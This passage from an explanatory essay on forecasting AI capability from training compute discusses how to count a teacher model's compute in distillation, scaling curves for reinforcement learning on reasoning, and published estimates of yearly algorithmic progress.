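Suppose that models trained without a teacher follow a sigmoid that passes 50% at 10^24 FLOP and rises by 1.5 in the logit with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer trains a student on 10^23 FLOP with a teacher that took 10^25 FLOP, and the student scores 50%. Ignoring the cost of running the teacher, the result depends on how the forecaster counts the teacher's training:

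| What the forecaster counts | Compute (FLOP) | Old curve's prediction | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student only | 10^23 | 18% | 10 |
| The student and the whole teacher | 1.01 × 10^25 | 82% | 0.1 |
| The student and a hundredth of the teacher | 2 × 10^23 | 26% | 5 |

Distillation improves efficiency tenfold by the first count but wastes nine tenths of the compute by the second. The third count assumes that the teacher has 100 students, though 12 are enough for the gain to exceed 1.

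Counting the teacher's compute also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the same teacher has two smaller students, trained with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, that score 5% and 18%, and that distillation is worth a tenfold increase in compute for each. Plotted by their own compute, the three students lie on a curve parallel to the old one, shifted left by a factor of ten. Adding all of the teacher's compute to each student's puts the three totals between 1.0001 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, so scores seem to rise from 5% to 50% with almost no extra compute.

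Dividing the teacher's compute among 100 students produces a less obvious distortion. The three students' totals become 1.01, 1.1 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the slope between the two larger ones is 5.8 per tenfold increase in compute, almost four times the true slope. A forecaster who extended that line to 4 × 10^23 FLOP would predict a score of 85%, but a student with that total would score only 67% if the tenfold gain continued to hold. Adding the same amount of teacher compute to every student steepens the slope, which could be mistaken for a recipe that scales much better.

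Another drawback is that a shared count is never final. Each new student reduces the share assigned to earlier ones, so their points on the chart keep moving left.

The compute needed to run the teacher depends heavily on the form of distillation. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and the student has 10 billion parameters. Generating 10 billion tokens of reasoning traces takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4% of the student's training compute. If the student instead learns by matching the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining, the teacher has to process about 1.7 trillion tokens. That takes 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly seven times the student's training compute.

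How much compute to count for a distilled model depends on the question. A developer who already has a teacher should count the compute used to train the student and run the teacher. A forecaster should do the same when estimating how soon others can copy an existing capability with little compute. Estimating the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time also requires counting all the compute used to train the teacher. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds have to make a similar choice.

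### Undisclosed teachers

All these counts require the forecaster to know that the model had a teacher. A distilled model has the same architecture as an ordinary one, and its parameter count and number of pretraining tokens don't show whether a teacher was used. If the developer trained it on the teacher's written answers, the teacher's owner may not know either, since anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. *NebulaExp-8B* criticizes most published work on post-training for withholding details of its data and training recipes.

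An outsider could easily have missed that DeepSeek-V3 learned from a teacher model. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report discloses that during post-training the company distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series. R1 itself came out only in January 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists the finished V3 at 39.2% on the 2024 AIME without long reasoning, compared with 18.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. Without DeepSeek's disclosure, an outsider would probably have credited the whole difference to V3's mixture-of-experts architecture or its pretraining data. Even with the disclosure, an outsider can't tell from the score how much of the difference came from the teacher.

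*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. If the R1 version that taught V3 also started from that base, adding the teacher's full compute to V3's would count the same pretraining twice.

The distillation from R1 took place in post-training, so a forecaster could avoid its effect by comparing V3's base model with other base models. This wouldn't help if the pretraining data of any of those models included a teacher's text. A developer can include such text by accident, because web pages increasingly contain text written by language models.

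Developers often disclose that they used distillation without saying how much. DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, distilled from a later version of R1, that scores 86% on the 2024 AIME, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that the number of training questions is unspecified. The recipe for NebulaExp-8B is public, but its teachers' total contribution is still hard to calculate. Its developers started with 3.84 million samples from public datasets, with answers from various large models, and had two large Qwen models write new answers in a consistent style. To account for all the teachers, a forecaster would need the training compute of every model that contributed and the number of other students each had taught.

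## Experiments on reinforcement learning for reasoning

Distillation passes on reasoning ability that a teacher model already has. Developers produce that ability through reinforcement learning, which also teaches models to write much longer answers. Researchers have fitted scaling curves to this stage too. A curve fitted to the earlier part of a training run predicts the later part well, at least when the earlier part contains most of the improvement. It is much less useful for predicting what a different recipe would achieve.

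### How the training works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with a standard form of the method. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, reasoning at length before it commits to a result.
2. A program compares each result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
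3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the problem from the reward of each answer.
4. It makes the tokens in answers with a positive difference more likely, and those in answers with a negative difference less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −1, and 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are right. The average reward is −0.5, so each right answer scores 1.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below it. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time. Microsoft AI trained *MAI-Thinking-1*, a reasoning model described in a June 2026 technical report, only on problems where 10% to 80% of the model's attempts succeeded.

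Generating answers takes most of the hardware. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs did this and the other 16 updated the model.

### Two training budgets

Reasoning models use compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a chart with a single compute axis can't show the two amounts separately. The amount used for reinforcement learning was small at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, which was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

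A developer starting from that share could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold while raising total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5, so developers can scale up reinforcement learning very quickly for a while, but not indefinitely. OpenAI had already increased it more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, according to Khatri and colleagues.

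The unit of compute is also less settled than in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues count GPU-hours, which include time when GPUs are idle. One of their improvements reduces idle time by letting some GPUs keep generating answers while others update the model, so part of the gain in GPU-hours might disappear if they measured compute in FLOP instead.

Changes in inference compute also complicate the comparison. Microsoft AI limited its model's answers to 8,000 tokens early in training and raised the limit in stages to 128,000. A higher score at the end of training reflects both the training and the longer answers, which users pay for every time they run the model.

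### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They held out 1,000 problems from a training set of about 53,000 and measured the model's pass rate, the share of its answers that were right, every 100 steps. They then fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other constants are:

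- A, the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as C grows.
- C_mid, the midpoint, where the model has made half of its total gain.
- B, the steepness. Reaching 90% of the gain takes 9^(1/B) times the midpoint compute, or 3.6 times if B is 1.7.

This is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, like the benchmark curves described earlier, but much steeper than the invented examples. With B = 1.7, the quantity inside σ rises by 3.9 with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.5 in those examples. The model goes from 10% to 90% of its gain as compute grows 13-fold.

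The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. Scores rise quickly in this period, and in less stable recipes they can depart from the later trend. For the longest run, including the early data did not change the fitted ceiling.

The choice of formula mattered more. A power law fitted to the 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hour portion of the longest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The run levelled off near 0.65, and the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 from either starting point.

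That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and the fit to its first half gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The prediction for the end of the run is then

(10,909/100,000)^1.70 ≈ 0.023, and 1/(1 + 0.023) ≈ 0.977

so the model should have made 97.7% of its total gain. If the starting pass rate is assumed to be 0.30, the forecast is 0.30 + 0.345 × 0.977, or 0.637. Starting from 0.20 changes it only to 0.635. The measured pass rate followed the predicted curve closely.

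This was an easier test than a doubling of compute suggests. By the same formula, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours, so the second half of the run added only about 1.6 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error for a fitted ceiling at 2 points, based on three repeated runs. A prediction of no further improvement would have missed by less than that margin.

Their other successful forecasts also started late on the curve. They predicted a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model up to 45,000 hours from its first 16,000, and runs with the standard settings up to 16,000 hours from the first 8,000. In both cases, the published constants imply that the model had made about 90% of its gain by the end of the fitted period. The forecasts show that the curve levels off as the formula predicts, but they are weak evidence that anyone could estimate the ceiling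 from only the first third of the gain.

### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings from their trials into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its fitted constants depend on the batch size, the permitted length of answers and the model:

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
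| Same, with batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Same as the first, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers raise the ceiling but slow early progress. With a starting pass rate of 0.30, these constants give a pass rate after 4,000 hours of 0.52 for the standard run and 0.35 for the large-batch run. The large-batch run catches up at around 38,000 hours. A developer who compared the two in short trials would choose the standard run, which has the lower ceiling.

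Switching the loss function from DAPO to CISPO also raised the ceiling substantially in the early trials. DAPO, the older method, ignores a token once its probability has changed too much since the model wrote the answer. CISPO uses every token but limits the weight of each. The software that writes answers and the software that updates the model also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer reduces this mismatch, and that change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

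Other choices mostly affected efficiency, including how the algorithm averages the loss over answers, how it rescales rewards and whether it penalises long answers. The paper is inconsistent about two more. Its abstract lists how answer generation is coordinated with model updates, and how training problems are selected, among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. But according to an appendix, the coordination method changes the ceiling, and in one of the trials the ceiling was higher when training dropped problems that the model already solved almost every time.

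The distinction also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL recipe, every ceiling stayed within the 2-point margin of error. The precision fix had added 9 points in the early recipe, but in the finished one it made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger mixture-of-experts model. Returning to DAPO lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the model would need 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain. As with improvements to the transformer, a forecaster can't add up gains measured separately.

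Some recipes have no stable ceiling. When too many answers are cut off at the length limit, training can become unstable and scores fall. A recipe based on DeepSeek's published method broke down this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid always rises, so it can't predict such a collapse. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of answers cut off, because runs with the standard batch size typically failed once that share reached 10% to 15%.

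### Straight lines

Other researchers have found relationships with no ceiling in sight. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for a total of 63 trained models. Their measure, L, is the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong:

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

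For a model with N parameters, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). Larger models have a higher k, which approaches a limit, K, according to the formula k = KN/(N + N₀). If N₀ were 8 billion, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model would have 80% of the maximum k and a 72-billion-parameter model 90%. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The prediction was close, and the same form fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

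Taken literally, this formula predicts that every model will eventually make no errors. Khatri and colleagues found that a power law gave the same wrong prediction on their longest run. The two sets of results are compatible if the models Tan and colleagues studied were still on the rising part of a curve that levels off later.

The term "log-linear" has more than one meaning in this research. Tan and colleagues mean that the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line. More often, it means that the score itself rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute. Microsoft AI uses the term to describe MAI-Thinking-1's improvement on tests including competition mathematics and difficult programming problems over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

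Microsoft AI, however, changed its recipe during its model's long climb in mathematics and science. The developers raised the limit on answer length several times and sometimes replaced the base model with a newer one. To restart after a collapse or switch to a new base model, they fine-tuned the base model on about a million of the previous model's answers and then resumed reinforcement learning. Each change could have raised the performance ceiling before the model reached it. The steady improvement therefore reflects the developers' success in finding better recipes, and a curve fitted to it would assume that they will keep finding them. Scores also can't rise past a test's maximum. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so it can gain at most 3 more points there.

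Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line with the sigmoid. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 48,000 mathematics problems and fitted both formulas to its scores over the first 200 steps. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They repeated the experiment in a second run with 5,000 programming problems added.

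A straight line and a sigmoid both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on mathematics and a second subject levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. Both runs used the same base model and algorithm, so a fairly small change to the training problems was enough to change which formula predicted better.

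Extrapolation to twice the compute was reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for individual programming and planning tests. Even in mathematics, checking a forecast at twice the compute can't reveal much about the ceiling. With the constants of the 100,000-hour run and a starting pass rate of 0.30, a straight line tangent to the sigmoid at its midpoint is only 1 percentage point too high at twice the midpoint compute, but 16 points too high at 100,000 hours. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a forecaster can't use a good fit there to decide which one to extend.

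### How pretraining affects the ceiling

The larger mixture-of-experts model in the table has a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, but it differs in both size and pretraining. To separate such effects, researchers have to vary both the pretraining and reinforcement learning budgets, which is very expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both using smaller models that play chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to solve puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

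Most of these runs ended before scores levelled off, so Shen and colleagues could not estimate their ceilings reliably. They fitted a straight line to each run instead and combined the results in a single formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the reinforcement-learning compute. C_ref is a fixed reference of 10^20 FLOP. The first term is the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and g is the improvement in score for each tenfold increase in C_RL.

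Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at 10^20 FLOP. The slope g also rose with the number of pretraining tokens. If one model gains 4 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and another, pretrained on more text, gains 6, a hundredfold increase adds 8 points to the first model's score and 12 to the second's. The pretraining and reinforcement learning budgets interact, so a forecaster can't estimate the benefit of reinforcement learning on one base model and add it to the score of another.

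Shen and colleagues could fit a full sigmoid only for the 20-million-parameter model, because only its runs were long enough. There, a lower pretraining loss also predicted a higher ceiling. They then checked the straight-line results with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, starting reinforcement learning from 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens, and found the same pattern. But all 14 came from one pretraining recipe, so the test doesn't show that loss would rank models pretrained on different data.

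The share of problems that a base model can solve when given many attempts is not a strict limit on what it can solve after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only drew out abilities that the base model already had, developers could use this share to estimate the ceiling in advance. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning usually raised the single-attempt score but lowered this share, especially in mathematics, which suggests that it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

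It is harder to say whether the additional solutions are new abilities. Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it promoted some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also reinforced wrong moves.

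The ceiling depends partly on how often the base model succeeds by chance. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct answer to learn from. A better base model, more attempts or easier practice problems could each make that problem learnable. This is a reason to expect ceilings to move when developers change the recipe, even if reinforcement learning creates no new abilities.

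### Predicting the next recipe

Khatri and colleagues fit their curves with the model and training data fixed, and they measure success on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Within those limits, a developer can run two recipes for a few thousand GPU-hours, estimate both curves and drop the recipe that seems likely to level off early.

None of this gives the ceiling of a recipe that nobody has run. If a forecaster had a perfect curve for the early recipe, with its ceiling of 0.52, just before the developers introduced the precision fix, the forecast for a very long run with the fix would be 9 percentage points too low. That is more than four times the margin of error, so the fix is a regime change for that curve. More compute under the early recipe would not have closed the gap, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value once the new recipe passes the old one's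 ceiling, as with the ensembles trained on limited text.

Developers can see scores from partway through a run, but outsiders often see only the finished model. That gives them one point, which isn't enough to fit a curve with a midpoint, a steepness and a ceiling. Outsiders could compare successive models from the same company, but those usually differ in pretraining and answer length as well as reinforcement learning.

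Gains on problems like those used in training may not carry over to other tests either. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out training problems was still rising. A forecaster who relied on the fitted curve would have expected both to keep improving.

### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

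The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute far less efficiently than pretraining, partly because it gives the model less information per token. In pretraining, each token can teach the model up to 16 bits at first, and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most one bit from a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is 3 million times less. The model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, an attempt provides 0.47 bits.

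Ord also argues that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. For each test, he estimated how much better the newer model would be if it wrote answers of the same length as the older one, and attributed the rest to inference compute:

| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Gain from longer answers |
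|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| A mock version of the AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

On the first test, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. If Ord is right, a developer has to pay for most of the benefit with every answer, rather than once for training.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who estimated that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly ten times the compute, attribute about half of the improvement to the training itself. They base this on how well the newer model does with its reasoning mode switched off. Ord objects that even in this mode it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of that half also came from inference compute. Any such division is partly arbitrary, because reinforcement learning taught the model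 to make good use of a long answer, and the older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens.

The information argument gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, as Ord acknowledges. A model may not use all the information in pretraining text. Much of that text also helps little with solving problems, whereas feedback on whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt.

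Shen and colleagues provide a more direct test because they measure both pretraining and reinforcement learning in FLOP. If reinforcement learning were tens of thousands of times less useful per unit of compute than pretraining, the best plan would give it almost no compute. In their experiments, the reinforcement learning share that gave the best first-attempt score grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, extra compute was often better used on pretraining. The chess puzzles had short solutions, so the experiments don't test Ord's claim about tasks that take a million tokens.

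Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the areas developers choose to train, with less of the broad improvement that came from pretraining. Some evidence supports this. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, but barely helped with programming or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues got mixed results. After Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same problems, their performance on other subjects often moved in opposite directions. At Microsoft AI, adding mathematics and science problems to the training mixture improved the model's software engineering and tool use, but training on those practical tasks neither helped nor harmed its mathematics and science.

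## Comparisons of released models at known training compute

In an experiment, a researcher can change the data or the architecture and keep the rest of the recipe fixed. Released models usually differ in many ways at once, but they include the large commercial models that outside researchers can't afford to reproduce. Plotting their benchmark scores against estimated training compute shows whether newer models score higher than older ones with the same compute, but not why.

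The training compute used in these comparisons is often a guess. Outsiders can estimate it for an open model as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but the developers of most leading commercial models don't publish those numbers. If a new model used three times as much compute as an outsider thinks, its apparent compute-equivalent gain is three times too large. Developers often keep the recipe secret too, so a gain from distilling an undisclosed teacher model can look just like a gain from a better architecture.

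Later models also tend to be larger. Suppose each year developers use four times as much compute and a recipe that doubles the value of every FLOP. Effective compute then grows eightfold each time actual compute grows fourfold, and the fitted curve is 1.5 times as steep as it would be under a fixed recipe. The curve fits well, but its slope includes the gains from better recipes as well as those from more compute. Separating the two requires models that don't follow this trend, such as small recent ones, or models of several sizes trained with the same recipe.

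### The gain from reasoning training

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used released models to produce the tenfold estimate for early reasoning models that Ord partly disputes. Their August 2025 method works as follows:

1. They take one developer's models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a sigmoid from pretraining compute to benchmark score.
2. They pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model that the developer probably built it from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
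3. They find the compute at which the sigmoid reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. They divide that figure by the ordinary model's training compute.

With the sigmoid used earlier, the calculation is

gain = C*/C_base, where log₁₀ C* = (ln(S/(1 − S)) − b₀)/b₁

Here S is the reasoning model's score and C_base is the ordinary model's compute. Suppose the ordinary model lies on the curve at 50%, the reasoning model scores 80%, and b₁ is 1.5. The logit rises by 1.39. Dividing by b₁ gives 0.92 factors of ten in compute, so the gain is 10^0.92, or about 8.4.

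Ho and Berg compared o1 with GPT-4o and found a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They think reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute of the models they examined. A curve that predicts performance from pretraining compute would therefore have badly underestimated o1, and including the compute used for reasoning training would hardly have helped.

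The result depends heavily on the slope of the sigmoid. OpenAI improved its recipes as it built larger GPT models, which probably makes the fitted slope too steep and the estimated gain too small. In the example, a slope of 2.0 instead of 1.5 would reduce the gain from 8.4-fold to 4.9-fold. The estimate is also unreliable near the top of a benchmark, where a few ambiguous questions could double it. With a slope of 1.5, a score of 95% implies a 92-fold gain and a score of 97% implies a 208-fold gain. Very large gains also refer to hypothetical models, because there isn't enough text to train an ordinary model with that much compute.

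Few pairs of released models are suitable for measuring the effect of a recipe change. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case comparing o3 with GPT-4o would also pick up differences between the two base models. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 would miss whatever V3 gained from being distilled from an earlier R1, which was built on DeepSeek-V2.5, though the two models otherwise seem well matched.

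The only pair of models Ho and Berg could use from outside OpenAI was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had to assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. With the largest allowance for thinking, the gain on a mock version of the AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

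The roughly even split between gains from training and gains from longer answers, which Ord disputes, also comes from this pair, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. The gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold from each. Longer answers take more compute each time the model is used, since extended thinking multiplied its output by 10 to 20.

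About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed almost no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that developers find it easier to train for tasks with checkable answers, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern, because reasoning models also improved on a test of physics in images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers. Checkable tasks are overrepresented in benchmarks, so the share of real work with no gain could easily be larger than a tenth.

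### Why yearly estimates differ so much

Forecasters usually want a rate of progress rather than the gain from one technique. Published estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given capability range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

The 3-fold figure comes from the 2024 paper whose 22,000-fold estimate Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. The paper covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Its statistical model predicts performance from a model's parameters, training tokens and date, with a date term that represents efficiency improving by a constant factor each year. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, now criticises this approach in Epoch AI's newsletter because it implicitly assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth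 rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, which would mean an improvement of 13% a year instead of 3-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models on a single capability scale. A model's score on a benchmark rises along a sigmoid as its capability increases, and is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

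They then assumed that capability, Q, depends on compute as

Q = k·ln C + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with the log of training compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. k was estimated within families of models that share a recipe, so that gains from better recipes weren't attributed to compute. Each model's b was then calculated from its capability and compute. Among frontier models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, this means the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

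Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The choice of family changes the answer a great deal:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, most efficient recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 30 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

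The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. The last row is an example of the bias from later models being larger. When Ho and colleagues pooled all recipes, they got a steeper slope and slower apparent progress. They can't explain why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope. They also assume that recipes change only b, because they have too little data to test whether k changes too.

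MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their compute over time. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

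The compute needed to reach a given capability can be expected to fall faster for developers who are catching up, partly because they can train on answers from a model that already has it. Suppose a model first reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, one developer reaches it with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without a teacher model, and another reaches it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP by distillation. The compute needed has fallen 5-fold without distillation and 50-fold with it.

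The method also biases the estimate upward. Suppose ten models used the same compute, but outsiders' estimates of that compute are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about a third of the true value, and that model sets the record for least compute. As more models come out, the record keeps falling even if nobody becomes more efficient.

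The first model to reach a capability level can use unusually more training compute than it needs. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain to a year gives a 240-million-fold gain. When they applied a similar method to their own capability scale, they found yearly gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold across levels, with a median of about 10-fold.

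Using the wrong rate can cause a large forecasting error. Suppose a curve predicts that a model with next year's compute would score 50% under today's recipe, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.5 to the logit. A 3-fold gain in effective compute raises the forecast to 67%, and a 6-fold gain raises it to 76%. The two catch-up rates raise it to 86% and 94%. Catch-up rates are suitable for predicting when models trained with less compute will match today's best, but they would probably make a forecast of the best models much too high.

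### Objections to the yearly figures

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that training-efficiency figures greatly exaggerate the rate of invention. Building on Gundlach and colleagues, he objects that the 3-fold estimate counts the growing advantage of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule as new progress each year. Apart from these two changes, he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

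Byrnes also questions a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress now runs at about 4-fold a year. That rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, and Byrnes doubts even 3,000-fold. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might get 60% of the theoretical maximum from its chips, then buy more chips and fall to 40% because the connections between them are slow. Its engineers then restore the 60% with better software. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at 60%, it has counted the same improvement twice.

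As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open training project. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests this 600-fold saving could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster software and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of training operations, and their combined 40-fold gain over seven years works out to about 1.7-fold a year. He stresses that he isn't an expert and hasn't checked the breakdown. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the comparison leaves out gains that appear only at larger scale.

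Ho has doubts about the high figures. Improvement of 10-fold a year would have compounded to about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems implausible from changes in architecture alone. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both matter but isn't convinced that they explain an improvement that large. None of the yearly estimates fully covers post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Developers also train for benchmarks, which probably makes progress look somewhat faster than it is.

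He still considers rapid progress likely because several methods support that conclusion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or 30- to 3,000-fold over roughly five years. His best guess for all stages of training together is 10-fold a year, but his 80% interval is wide, from 2- to 50-fold.

### Training on the test task

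A model can also score higher on a benchmark at the same compute because it was better prepared for the test. Developers may include question-and-answer examples in pretraining, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes these practices from leaking test questions into the training data, which is cheating. Such preparation is legitimate, but it makes models that were prepared differently hard to compare.

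They tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. They fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θ·N + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c_e, then rises linearly with log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

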